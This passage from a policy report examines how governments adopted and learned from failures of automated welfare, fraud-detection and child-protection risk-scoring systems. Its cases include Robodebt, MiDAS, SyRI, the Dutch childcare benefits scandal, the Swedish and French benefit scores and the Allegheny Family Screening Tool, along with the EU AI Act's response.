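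That argument justifies counting portals, but not treating the count as a sign of quality, as the words "maturity" and "best practice" encourage people to do. A government that copies a leader's system because of the leader's rank has learned that the system exists and is popular with assessors, but not whether it works. The rankings' makers could partly address this without new fieldwork by recording whether an auditor or court had found a scored system unlawful, though this would favour countries with weak courts.

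### Why there is little evidence of failure to share

The OECD's survey of its members contains the most useful figures on this question. Chapter 3 of the 2026 Outlook, OECD's *Governing digital investment and capabilities to deliver at scale* (2026), follows digital projects from approval to completion:

| OECD members in 2025 | Number out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Give a central digital body a say in which projects take priority | 33 |
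| Estimate a project's value or cost beforehand | 33 |
| Monitor projects centrally while they are under way | 31 |
| Publish progress or monitoring data online | 17 |
| Have a common method for evaluating projects | 16 |
| Do cost-benefit analysis of completed projects | 9 |

The share of countries doing cost-benefit analysis afterwards was 27% in 2023, when 33 countries had data, and 25% in 2025. That is nine countries in both years. Germany and the United States are missing from the 2025 figures.

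Most of these governments promise benefits before a project starts, but few check afterwards whether the project delivered them. A foreign official who asks how a system turned out will therefore often get only the forecast. The OECD warns that governments that don't check may repeat avoidable mistakes. Other governments also lose the chance to learn from those mistakes.

Existing monitoring would help only a little, because most of it tracks whether projects have met their milestones and spent their budgets. Denmark's national IT council, for example, publishes traffic-light ratings of large projects twice a year. A reader abroad could see from such ratings that a project was in trouble during construction, but not that a benefits system delivered on time and within budget had then wrongly refused people for years. According to the OECD, completed projects tend to be evaluated sporadically,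 when a particular project requires it or an audit or outside review prompts it.

More cost-benefit analysis would not necessarily expose this kind of harm. Suppose a fraud-detection system costs €10 million and cuts benefit payments by €30 million, including €12 million that people were entitled to. An analyst who counts every cut as a saving reports a net gain of €20 million, while one who excludes the wrongful cuts reports €8 million. Counting the cost of appeals and the hardship of those who lost money would reduce the gain further. The wrongful cuts can't be identified from the accounts alone, so someone has to check a sample of cases by hand.

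The nine governments also have reasons to be selective about what they publish. Iceland's digital agency has a common toolkit for assessing finished projects and has published evaluations with figures for the benefits of services such as the digital mailbox. These evaluations may be sound, but an agency that promotes digital services has little incentive to start with those that disappointed. Independent assessors, such as those New Zealand uses for its high-risk projects, have less reason to be selective.

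### Databases of AI incidents

Auditors, courts and complaints bodies record most of the failures described so far, but each covers only its own country or institution, in its own language. Two public databases try to collect failures involving AI from around the world.

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in 2020, and a non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. Anyone can submit a news article or other report of harm, or near harm, in which an AI system seems to have played a part. Editors review the submissions, group reports of the same event under one numbered incident, and list the organisations alleged to have built and used the system. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, launched in 2023, instead uses software to scan news worldwide, pick out articles about AI incidents, group those about the same event and sort them by features such as industry and type of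 harm.

An official about to buy software could search either database for similar systems within minutes. But both rely mainly on press reports, so they are unlikely to provide an early warning and they miss failures that nobody has publicised. Much automated administration is also not obviously AI. A registry that compares records with an income limit, or a formula with fixed weights, may qualify or not, depending on the definition and the editor.

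There is little sign that governments consult these databases before they copy a system. None of the adopters in the earlier cases is known to have done so, although many chose their systems before the databases existed. The Jamaican and Kenyan judges who considered Aadhaar's problems ruled before the AI Incident Database opened, so news of failure could reach other countries without it.

The tools that OECD members use to manage digital projects suggest how officials could use a database of failures. Australia releases money for some riskier projects in stages, Canada asks departments for a short concept case before a full business case, and Lithuania scores proposals on feasibility and cybersecurity. Officials have to justify a project in writing at each of these points, and a government could also require them to search for failures of similar systems abroad. The OECD reports that 28 of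 the 36 governments' central digital bodies carried out dedicated risk assessments for at least some projects in 2025. These assessments give priority to security and continuity of service, followed by outdated technology. Officials often complete them to get approval and rarely return to them, so there would be no obvious place to record a failure that became public after the contract was signed.

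## Automated welfare debt and fraud detection in Australia and Europe

Between about 2010 and 2015, welfare agencies in Australia, France, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and the American state of Michigan began using software to find people who had been overpaid. Several of these systems went wrong in similar ways. None had an obvious promoter spreading it between governments, as the poverty formulas in the World Bank's loans and Estonia's X-Road did. The agencies may each have decided to use such software independently.

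### Australia's Robodebt

The Australian scheme that came to be known as Robodebt ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. The benefits agency took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the period and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the two differed, the person had to explain why. Anyone who could not give enough information owed a debt, which the agency could take out of later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

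The error was to spread a year's income evenly across fortnights, because Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. In a simplified example with invented rules, the benefit is $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $1,600 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights. Her tax record shows $20,800 for the year, an average of $800 a fortnight.

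| Invented data, per fortnight out of work | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $800 |
| Benefit she should get | $550 | $200 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $350 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | $0 | $4,550 |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the software bills her for $4,550. In general, as long as the average income is low enough to leave some benefit payable, the false debt is

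$$D=\sum_{t}\left[R(\bar y)-R(y_t)\right],\qquad R(y)=0.5\,\max(0,\;y-100)$$

where the sum runs over the fortnights on benefit, $y_t$ is the real income in each and $\bar y$ is the average. If pay is steady, every term is zero and the method works. But people who claim unemployment benefits often have unsteady pay, and data that the departments already held showed as much, according to Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

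To clear the debt, the woman would have to prove what she had earned in each fortnight. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some people needed payslips that were several years old. The agency had matched tax and benefit records before, but staff had looked into the differences. Carney, a professor of social security law, describes Robodebt as little more than the same process without the staff.

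In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income, so averaging might be unlawful. A policy adviser also warned that debts calculated by averaging could be wrong. In February 2015 ministers were told in a briefing that the scheme would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed the briefing and asked for the idea to be developed. By 3 March the proposal prepared for cabinet stated that no new law was necessary and did not mention averaging. The government expected its package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme.

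According to a settlement judgment by a federal judge, Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Carney, drawing on the official inquiry, gives 794,000 debts against 526,000 people, totalling $1.751 billion. The sums nearly agree, so the counts of people probably differ in whether they include those whose debts were only partly based on averaging.

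APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an official summary, records that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued for almost three more years. A tribunal that reviews benefit decisions repeatedly rejected income averaging, but its rulings settled only individual cases. The ombudsman examined the scheme without testing whether it was lawful. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that averaging could not support a debt. The government stopped relying on it that November, and on 27 November the Federal Court made an order, with the government's agreement, that one woman's debt was unlawful.

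A class action led to a first settlement of about $112 million in 2021. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, then ran from August 2022 to July 2023 and uncovered thousands of unseen documents. It found that the cabinet had approved the scheme based on a misleading proposal, and criticised Morrison for not asking about the missing legal change. Its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) made 57 recommendations. One was a legal framework for automated decisions that would give people a clear way to seek review and let outside experts examine the rules and algorithms. Another was a body with the power to audit such systems.

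The documents also let the victims argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. It covers some people who developed a psychiatric illness after a Robodebt contributed to a relative's death. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects the larger, individually assessed payments to start in mid-2028, nine years after the scheme ended.

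Individuals have faced fewer consequences. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). The NACC cleared Morrison and attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*.

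### An earlier system in Michigan

Michigan had already made much the same mistake in October 2013, when the state's unemployment agency let MiDAS, a new computer system that cost about $50 million, decide fraud cases by itself. The state later acknowledged that 93% of the findings nobody reviewed were wrong. By the time of an early settlement, it had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings made up to August 2015 were false, and it was still checking, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*.

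MiDAS also searched six years of old claims and added large fines automatically (Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024)). The claimants in a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, said that MiDAS used "income spreading", which divided a worker's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks, so a person who had truthfully reported no pay in some of those weeks appeared to have lied. Robodebt made the same error when it averaged income over fortnights.

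Even so, the Australian scheme can be fully explained without Michigan. Its designers were civil servants in Canberra who wanted to automate a check that their own staff already did. The dates also make copying unlikely. The Australian cabinet approved the scheme in the first half of 2015, and the first lawsuits over MiDAS began that year. No known document shows whether any Australian official had heard of MiDAS by then.

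Ignorance is harder to excuse after early 2017, because by then Michigan had admitted the error rate and settled a first lawsuit, and Robodebt would run for almost three more years. An Australian official who searched for similar systems would have found one that used the same arithmetic and had a published result. But the government was ignoring its own lawyers and tribunal, so a report from an American state would probably have changed little.

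Compensation took even longer in Michigan than in Australia. Claimants in the main state case, *Bauserman*, sued in 2015. The Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) announced a $20 million deal seven years later, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. The deal covers about 3,000 people (Carr 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

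### Two scandals in the Netherlands

The Netherlands had two separate scandals, which people often confuse because both involved risk profiles and both came to a head in 2020.

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a system of the Dutch social affairs ministry. From 2014, a law let municipalities and national agencies combine up to 17 kinds of data about residents, including data on work, tax, housing, debts and health insurance. An intermediary replaced the names with codes and ran the data through a risk model. It decoded only the records that the model flagged and sent them to the ministry's inspectors, who decided which ones to report to the participating agencies. The agencies used SyRI only in poorer districts and did not tell residents that the model had flagged them.

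A group of civil rights organisations and a trade union federation sued the Dutch government. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that a state may use new technology against fraud, but objected that nobody outside the government, including the court, could check how the model worked. The government had kept the model secret so that people could not learn to evade it. The government did not appeal.

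The Dutch childcare benefits scandal happened at the tax authority, which pays parents part of the cost of childcare. From 2013 the authority used its own model to choose applications for closer checks, and for several years one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. Officials then treated small faults, such as a missing signature or an unpaid share of the fees, as grounds for reclaiming the whole year's benefit. Parents received bills for tens of thousands of euros. The first official estimates put the number affected at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000 victims.

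The model selected many of the victims, but the all-or-nothing rule, which officials and judges applied by hand, ruined them. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 called the result an unprecedented injustice and blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021, but its largest party came first again in the election two months later.

In December 2022 journalists reported that the ministry was still combining data to pick out households in poor districts, using a reduced version of SyRI. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a law on data sharing between public bodies and private partners, which took effect in 2025. Opponents called it "Super SyRI". The nickname exaggerates somewhat, since the law is aimed mainly at organised and financial crime, but the Dutch data protection authority had advised the senate to reject it.

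The student finance agency used its own model to decide whose housing grant to check. It gave higher risk scores to vocational students, younger students and those living close to their parents. Students from migrant families were more often in these groups, and the agency accused them of fraud much more often. The agency had used the model since 2012, kept using it after the SyRI judgment and the fall of the government, and stopped only after journalists published their findings in 2023. The minister apologised in 2024, and the government set aside €61 million to repay about 10,000 students.

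### Denmark, Sweden and France after 2020

Denmark kept its fraud models. Amnesty International reported in November 2024 that the Danish benefits agency used up to 60 of them. One, called "Really Single", flagged pensioners and parents who claimed to live alone but whose living arrangements seemed unusual. Another scored people partly by their ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. Staff investigated the flagged cases. The agency gave Amnesty partly blacked-out documents and refused a joint audit, so Amnesty could describe what information the models used but not how often they were wrong. The agency rejected Amnesty's view that its system probably amounted to social scoring, which EU law bans.

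Sweden's social insurance agency had more warnings than any other agency described here. From 2013 it used machine learning to score benefit claimants, and a high score automatically started an investigation. One version scored parents who claimed benefits for staying home with a sick child.

In 2016 a government committee on privacy criticised the practice as citizen profiling. In 2018 the inspectorate that supervises the agency found that the model did not treat applicants equally, but the agency rejected the analysis, according to the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports (2024). In 2020 the agency's own data protection officer warned that the profiling had no legal basis, according to Computer Weekly.

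The agency refused to give the journalists the data behind the 2018 report, but they got it from the inspectorate. It covered just over 6,000 people whom the agency had investigated, some picked at random and the rest by the model (Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*). The random cases show how common mistakes are in each group. A model might select more women than men because women make more mistakes, so a fairer test compares how often it flags people who made none. If it flags 100 of 1,000 innocent women and 50 of 1,000 innocent men, an innocent woman is twice as likely to be investigated as an innocent man. On tests of this kind, the Swedish model disadvantaged women, people with foreign backgrounds, those on low incomes and those without a degree.

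Sweden's data protection authority (IMY) opened an inspection of the welfare agency's fraud-detection system in June 2025. The agency stopped using the system during the inspection (Computer Weekly), and IMY closed the case without ruling on the previous twelve years of use (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*). The agency therefore avoided an adverse decision, and agencies in other countries had no ruling to consult.

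France's family benefits agency, CNAF, has used a score since about 2010 to help decide whom to check. Every month its software processes data on more than 32 million people and calculates over 13 million scores. Low income, unemployment and receipt of disability or minimum income benefits all raise the score, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) by La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group and the lead plaintiff in a case against the agency.

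CNAF has defended the score as a tool for finding payment errors rather than fraudsters. Errors are probably more common among people whose income changes often and whose benefits have complicated rules, so a model trained to find errors will flag these people more often. The plaintiffs object that they are also the poorest claimants, who then face most of the checks. Both points can be true, and the legal question is whether finding more errors justifies the unequal burden.

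Fifteen organisations brought the case to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024 with *Application Instituting Proceedings*, a complaint drafted by Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh (2024). By January 2026 the number of plaintiffs had grown to 25. The French ombudsman told the court in October 2025 that the algorithm was discriminatory. The plaintiffs obtained an internal CNAF study from 2025 in which, by their account, the agency recognised discriminatory effects.

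On 15 January 2026 CNAF published the source code of its current model, which had come into use that month. The lawsuit concerns a decision made under the 2018 version, and La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court in February that CNAF had not yet answered its request for that version's code. The internal study covered both versions. The plaintiffs expected a hearing in spring 2026 and want the judges to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose answer would bind every member state.

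### Copying or similar pressures

| System | In use from | Public warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, family benefits score | About 2010 | 2025, ombudsman's opinion | New version and published code, January 2026 |
| Netherlands, student grants | 2012 | 2023, press investigation | Stopped 2023, repayments announced 2024 |
| Denmark, benefits models | After the agency's creation in 2012 | 2024, Amnesty International | Still in use at the time of the report |
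| Sweden, social insurance | 2013 | 2016 and 2018, official bodies | Dropped in 2025 during an inspection |
| Netherlands, childcare benefits | 2013 | 2017, national ombudsman | Inquiry in 2020, government resigned in 2021 |
| Michigan, MiDAS | October 2013 | 2015, lawsuits | Automatic decisions ended in 2015 |
| Netherlands, SyRI | 2014 | 2019, UN rapporteur | Struck down in February 2020 |
| Australia, Robodebt | July 2015 | 2016, press and public | Stopped in November 2019 |

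The eight systems have little in common, although their start dates, all within about five years of each other, might suggest diffusion. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, SyRI linked databases district by district, and the Swedish model learned from past cases. Even the Dutch systems belonged to different bodies that looked for different things. If one agency had copied another, the lawsuits should have revealed some shared formula or code. The one close match is between Michigan's income spreading and Australia's averaging, a shortcut that anyone with yearly or quarterly wage data might think of.

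The pressures were much more alike. Tax and benefit records were now digital and easy to compare. After the financial crisis governments wanted savings, and cutting fraud was a popular way to find them. Carney names efficiency and spending restraint as a key reason for such systems, and Morrison promised in January 2015 to be a strong "welfare cop on the beat". Separate invention is therefore the better explanation for these eight, though the general idea of scoring claimants may have spread through suppliers or professional networks without leaving much trace.

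The dates in the table also limit what these cases can show about learning from failure. When MiDAS's victims began to sue in 2015, seven of the eight systems were running and Australian officials had already drafted the Robodebt proposal for cabinet, so none of the agencies is likely to have adopted its system despite knowing of a foreign scandal. Only their later behaviour can test whether they learned from failure. Sweden kept its model for seven years after the inspectorate's report and five after the SyRI judgment. France replaced its model with another. Serbia's registry started after both Dutch scandals, but it checks records against fixed limits and does not score people, so its designers could have thought the Dutch cases irrelevant.

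### Who heard the warnings

News of the failures spread well among lawyers, campaigners and legislators. In October 2019 Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, presented a report on the digital welfare state to the General Assembly. Drawing on Robodebt, SyRI and India's Aadhaar, he warned that governments were heading for a "digital welfare dystopia". Australia gave up averaging the next month, but the report can't explain the decision because the Solicitor-General had delivered his advice before it came out.

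Alston had more direct influence in The Hague. He sent the SyRI court a submission arguing that the system singled out poor areas, and the judgment referred to it. A general warning about welfare software became part of the court's reasoning about one system, much as the Jamaican court had drawn on the dissent on Aadhaar.

Campaigners then cited the Dutch scandal in other countries. Amnesty called on Sweden to stop its scoring in November 2024 and warned of a scandal like the one in the Netherlands. The plaintiffs in France included foreign groups such as Germany's AlgorithmWatch and Poland's Panoptykon Foundation. Carney cites Dutch research in his article on Australia and finds that legal protections failed in much the same way in several countries.

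Examples of a benefits agency citing a foreign failure are much harder to find, perhaps partly because an internal note that ended a project would rarely become public. But the Swedish, Australian and French agencies all received warnings about their own systems from official bodies or their own staff and carried on. Agencies that dispute the findings of their own inspectorate are unlikely to act on a judgment from another country. The agencies also had savings targets and could say that the foreign system was technically different, which was usually true.

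Australia's government won the May 2019 election with Robodebt still running, and the Dutch prime minister stayed in office after the 2021 election. If Gilardi is right that right-wing governments watch election results more than policy results, both cases would have looked fairly safe politically to such governments abroad.

Amsterdam knew about the national scandals when it built a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate, and it took unusual care. It left out nationality, tested for bias, adjusted the training data and consulted welfare recipients, who opposed the plan. In a 2023 pilot, the corrected model no longer treated migrants worse, but it wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often and found no more real problems than caseworkers did. The city ended the project that year, according to a 2025 investigation published in *MIT Technology Review*. Amsterdam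 learned from earlier failures, but it first responded by trying to build a better system, and it gave up the idea only after seeing its own results.

### The EU's AI Act

The Dutch failures probably had their greatest effect on European law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year after the SyRI judgment and three months after the Dutch government fell. The proposal's list of high-risk uses included AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. The list alone is weak evidence of Dutch influence, because the Act does not name the Dutch cases and the Commission had planned a law on AI before the childcare scandal peaked.

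The evidence that news of failure spread is stronger for later events. In spring 2022 Dutch members of parliament voted for compulsory human rights assessments before public bodies use algorithms to judge people. That June, members of the European Parliament formally asked the Commission about the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, institutional racism and algorithms. The Commission's draft AI Act did not require users of AI to carry out human rights assessments. The European Parliament added this requirement in 2023, and the final law of 2024 requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems.

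The Act also bans social scoring. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines give the example of a welfare agency that estimates fraud risk from unrelated facts such as a spouse's nationality, which resembles the Dutch and Danish cases. The guidelines allow an agency to use data that are relevant to the benefit and lawfully collected. CNAF could argue that its data on income and employment meet both conditions, so the ban may do little for the French plaintiffs.

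The AI Act's other duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them, and public authorities that already use a high-risk system have until 2030 to comply. The Act covers only AI, and its preamble excludes software that merely carries out rules written by people, so it probably would not cover a European agency's copy of Robodebt's averaging. The agency would still have to obey the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions made entirely by machine, but it could avoid that restriction by having an official approve each debt.

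## Child-protection risk scores in the United States

The welfare agencies in Australia, Michigan and Europe probably built their fraud systems separately. The American systems that score reports of child neglect are more clearly related, because the same two researchers designed several of them. The best known is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used since August 2016. The county includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million people.

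### From phone call to score

Teachers, doctors, relatives and neighbours report children who may be in danger. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of every report of abuse, so the tool affects only the remaining reports, which mostly concern neglect. For these, a county employee called a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, describe how the tool fits in, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, gives the recent cut-offs:

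1. The screener records the allegation and the people in the household, and matches their names with the county's linked records. These cover earlier child protection cases, courts, jail, behavioural health services and births.
2. For each child, the software estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates.
3. It turns each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and uses the highest score in the household.
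4. If that score is 18 or more and a child is under 16, the screener sees a "high risk" notice instead of a number. The county then investigates unless a supervisor decides otherwise.
5. If every score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the software recommends closing the report.
6. In all other cases the screener sees the number and decides.

The investigator who visits the family never sees the score, and race is not one of the inputs. But the model predicts removal, a decision made by officials and judges, rather than maltreatment itself. If courts used to remove children from some kinds of family too readily, the model will give those families higher risk scores.

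Each score covers about 5% of the children in the old reports that the designers used to test the model. Even among children who score 20, courts remove fewer than half. Each family gets the highest score among its children, so large families tend to score higher. If each child had an independent 15% chance of scoring 18 or more, a family with $n$ children would reach that level with probability $1-0.85^n$, which is 15% for one child and 39% for three. Siblings usually have similar scores, so the real increase is smaller. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, gives the example of a report about a five-year-old who scores 5. The whole family counts as high risk because a 15-year-old sibling scores 18.

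### The study that New Zealand stopped

The idea came from New Zealand, where the Ministry of Social Development commissioned the University of Auckland to test whether government records could identify children at risk. The researchers studied children whose families had contact with the benefit system before the child turned two. The Hub's *Vulnerable children*, a government research record, reports that these children made up 83% of all those with confirmed maltreatment by age five, and rates the model's predictive power as fair, approaching good.

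Ministry officials then wanted to score all 60,000 babies born in one year and watch for two years to see whether the predictions came true (RNZ, *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'*, 2015). A new minister, Anne Tolley, stopped the study in November 2014. She wrote on the briefing papers, "Not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats" (Otago Daily Times, *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study*).

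Tolley objected to producing scores and then offering the families only the usual services, according to the Ministry of Social Development's *Predictive modelling questions and answers*. She did not reject prediction altogether. A month later the ministry decided to keep testing the model with staff, and it later ran a trial on families who had already been reported (Vine's *MSD trials Predictive Risk Modelling*). *Overhaul of Child, Youth and Family needs to be evidence-driven*, a commentary from the New Zealand Initiative think tank, questioned whether the minister would allow anyone to collect the evidence that reform needed.

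The social work scholar Emily Keddell had a different objection, that the model would probably have led officials to investigate more Māori families. The Associated Press (AP) reported her analysis in *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), an investigation of the American tools.

Allegheny County asked for proposals for a predictive model in 2014, the year Tolley stopped the study. It chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan, a New Zealand health economist who had worked on that country's model. The team included Emily Putnam-Hornstein, an American professor of social work (Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*). The people who designed the first model thus brought the idea to the United States.

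New Zealanders learned of Tolley's refusal in July 2015, a year before Allegheny began using its tool. By May 2016 an American advocacy group was citing the New Zealand research against such models (NCCPR's *New Zealand analysis should (but probably won't) burst the predictive analytics bubble* (2016)). Allegheny went ahead, but unlike the plan Tolley had stopped, its tool scored families who had already been reported, and officials would act on the scores. The county also commissioned an ethical review, which found the tool appropriate.

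In 2020 Allegheny started Hello Baby, a programme much closer to the abandoned New Zealand study. It sorts every newborn in the county into one of three groups by estimated risk of removal before age three. The county offers help to the highest-risk families, which answers Tolley's objection that nobody would act on the scores. However, programme staff must report any maltreatment they notice, so a family that accepts help also comes under closer watch.

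### Colorado, Los Angeles and Oregon

Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein told AP that they had expanded their work to at least half a dozen American cities and counties. They used the same method in each place but fitted a new formula to local records. Douglas County in Colorado commissioned a version in 2017 and was using it by January 2020. Larimer County, also in Colorado, began a trial that November.

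The Larimer model had fewer kinds of data than Allegheny's but many more cases, about 500,000 child reports from across Colorado. Its AUC was 0.76, against 0.72 for Allegheny's. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen child who was later removed above one who was not, so random guessing would score 0.5. Larimer also planned to show families their scores, but Allegheny refuses to, partly because its director fears that parents would stop asking for help.

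In Los Angeles County, the same designers developed a tool for reports that the county was already investigating. In 2022 the county was testing it in three offices, where it flagged the highest-risk cases for closer supervision. California had also spent $195,273 on a statewide screening model from Putnam-Hornstein's team, but dropped it over concerns about racial equity.

Oregon built its own Safety at Screening Tool, in use from 2018. It followed Allegheny's example but drew only on child protection records. Its designers added a "fairness correction" to reduce racial bias. Oregon had therefore noticed a weakness in the original and tried to fix it, as Amsterdam later did with its welfare model.

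*Family Surveillance by Algorithm*, a 2021 ACLU survey by Samant, Horowitz and colleagues, is the only national count of child-protection agencies' predictive tools. It found that agencies in at least 26 states and the District of Columbia had considered such tools, and that agencies in at least 11 states were using them. The team searched news reports, official documents and public records, and asked 54 ACLU branches, of which 47 replied. Of the 11 states, only Pennsylvania, Oregon and Colorado used a tool to decide which calls to investigate. The others mostly used theirs to review open cases or map neighbourhoods where maltreatment seemed likely.

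A newer count is hard to find, and the ACLU repeated the 2021 figures in its later audit. Such tools may have become more prominent across North America, as *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) says, but the 2021 survey had already found many agencies dropping them.

### Illinois and the first Los Angeles tool

Several of these agencies had bought Rapid Safety Feedback, an Eckerd Connects product that selects open cases for urgent review. Illinois ended its contract in December 2017 because the tool "didn't seem to be predicting much". It had flagged so many children as at risk of death or serious injury that caseworkers were overwhelmed, and it had missed some whose deaths made the news. Alaska stopped using the product in 2018 and Louisiana in 2019, and Ohio and Oklahoma had dropped it by 2021.

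This looks like the behaviour Volden found in welfare policy, where states dropped what was failing elsewhere. But the agencies that gave reasons mentioned their own experience. Alaska had trouble installing the tool and doubted its results, and Ohio decided to review a wider range of cases. Agencies could each have dropped a poor product without hearing about Illinois.

Indiana began using the product in January 2018, a month after Illinois cancelled it, and Ohio began a limited launch at about the same time. Both states had probably signed up before the bad news. But Indiana, Florida, Maine and New Hampshire were still using it in 2021, despite three years of public criticism.

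Los Angeles County had rejected a different screening tool, from the software company SAS, in 2017. In a trial, the tool had given high scores to 3,829 children who were not at risk, and officials could not see how the variables affected the scores. After this failure, the county changed suppliers but kept the idea of scoring families, and turned to Allegheny's designers for its next tool.

### The evidence on racial gaps

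In April 2022 AP published findings about Allegheny from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. Among children reported for neglect between August 2016 and May 2018, the tool flagged 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children for a "mandatory" investigation. Screeners disagreed with the tool about a third of the time. The county called the research hypothetical because staff could always overrule the tool.

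The researchers had also compared decisions made before the tool was introduced, decisions by staff who had it, and the decisions it would have made alone. The figures below come from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), which repeats the study with corrected data. They cover only the reports on which screeners had a choice.

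| Share of reported children investigated | Black | White | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (estimated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

On these numbers, the tool alone would have more than doubled the racial gap, but the gap hardly changed when staff used it. Allegheny never let the tool decide alone. The county's objection was weaker for the "mandatory" label, because that label set the default decision for real families. Supervisors overrode about a quarter of those defaults.

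The county sent the corrected data on 27 April 2022, two days before AP published. The main finding on race held, but the finding on accuracy reversed. In the first analysis the tool was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the staff who used it, and in the second it was two points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet say which was better.

The ACLU analysed the formula using the county's records from 2010 to 2014 and the weights from a later version of the tool. Under the county's rules, 33% of households with a Black member would have counted as high risk, against 20% of other households. Household size did not explain the gap. Some variables could never change in a family's favour, such as whether anyone in the household had ever been in the county jail, which was the case for 65% of Black households and 40% of the rest.

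When the ACLU's audit removed all the juvenile probation records from the model, the AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. The designers could therefore have left these records out with almost no loss of accuracy, so including them was a policy choice. The ACLU campaigns against these tools, but it used the designers' own measure for this calculation. The county did not respond to the ACLU's two requests for comment. The audit shows how the formula labels families, not what screeners then did.

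Rittenhouse and colleagues studied what screeners did. They used 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019 and compared the gap between reports involving Black and white children before and after the tool arrived. If $B$ and $W$ are the shares of these reports that the county investigated, the estimated effect is

$$(B_{\text{after}}-W_{\text{after}})-(B_{\text{before}}-W_{\text{before}})$$

The gap fell by 3.3 percentage points, from 10.9. Most of the improvement came among the highest scores, where the software recommends an investigation by default. The gap in removals within three months of a report fell by 1.7 points, or about half, but this estimate was significant only at the 10% level.

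They also checked for signs that the smaller gap had put children in danger. The share of reports that the county closed but that involved a child removed within six months fell from 1.50% to 1.17% for white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black children. Among the reports with the highest scores, however, more investigations ended without a removal. Some of those families may have received useful help, while others may have been investigated unnecessarily.

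The paper discloses that two of its three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract to the county, still work with the county on other projects, and have interests in a data consulting company. The third, Katherine Rittenhouse, did not help build the tool.

A weakness in the design matters more than these ties, because any change in the racial gap that happened at the same time is counted as an effect of the tool unless the analysis accounts for it. The gap also shrank sharply in 2016 and then partly widened again, though the reduction lasted among the highest scores. In 2022 the county had given AP an unpublished analysis by the developers that found no statistically significant effect on the gap.

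The Carnegie Mellon and Rittenhouse studies found similar gaps after the tool was introduced, 7.1 and about 7.6 points respectively, though the figures are not strictly comparable because one study counts children and the other counts reports. The results differ mainly on the period before the tool, which starts in 2015 in one study and 2010 in the other. Whether the tool narrowed the gap may therefore depend largely on which earlier years a researcher uses for comparison.

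### A randomised trial in Colorado

Larimer County's tool has stronger evidence behind it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial covering 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022. The teams that decided whether to investigate could see the tool's score for about half of the households, chosen at random. Children in those households later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the other children. The county carried out about the same number of investigations in both groups, but with the score it chose better which cases to investigate.

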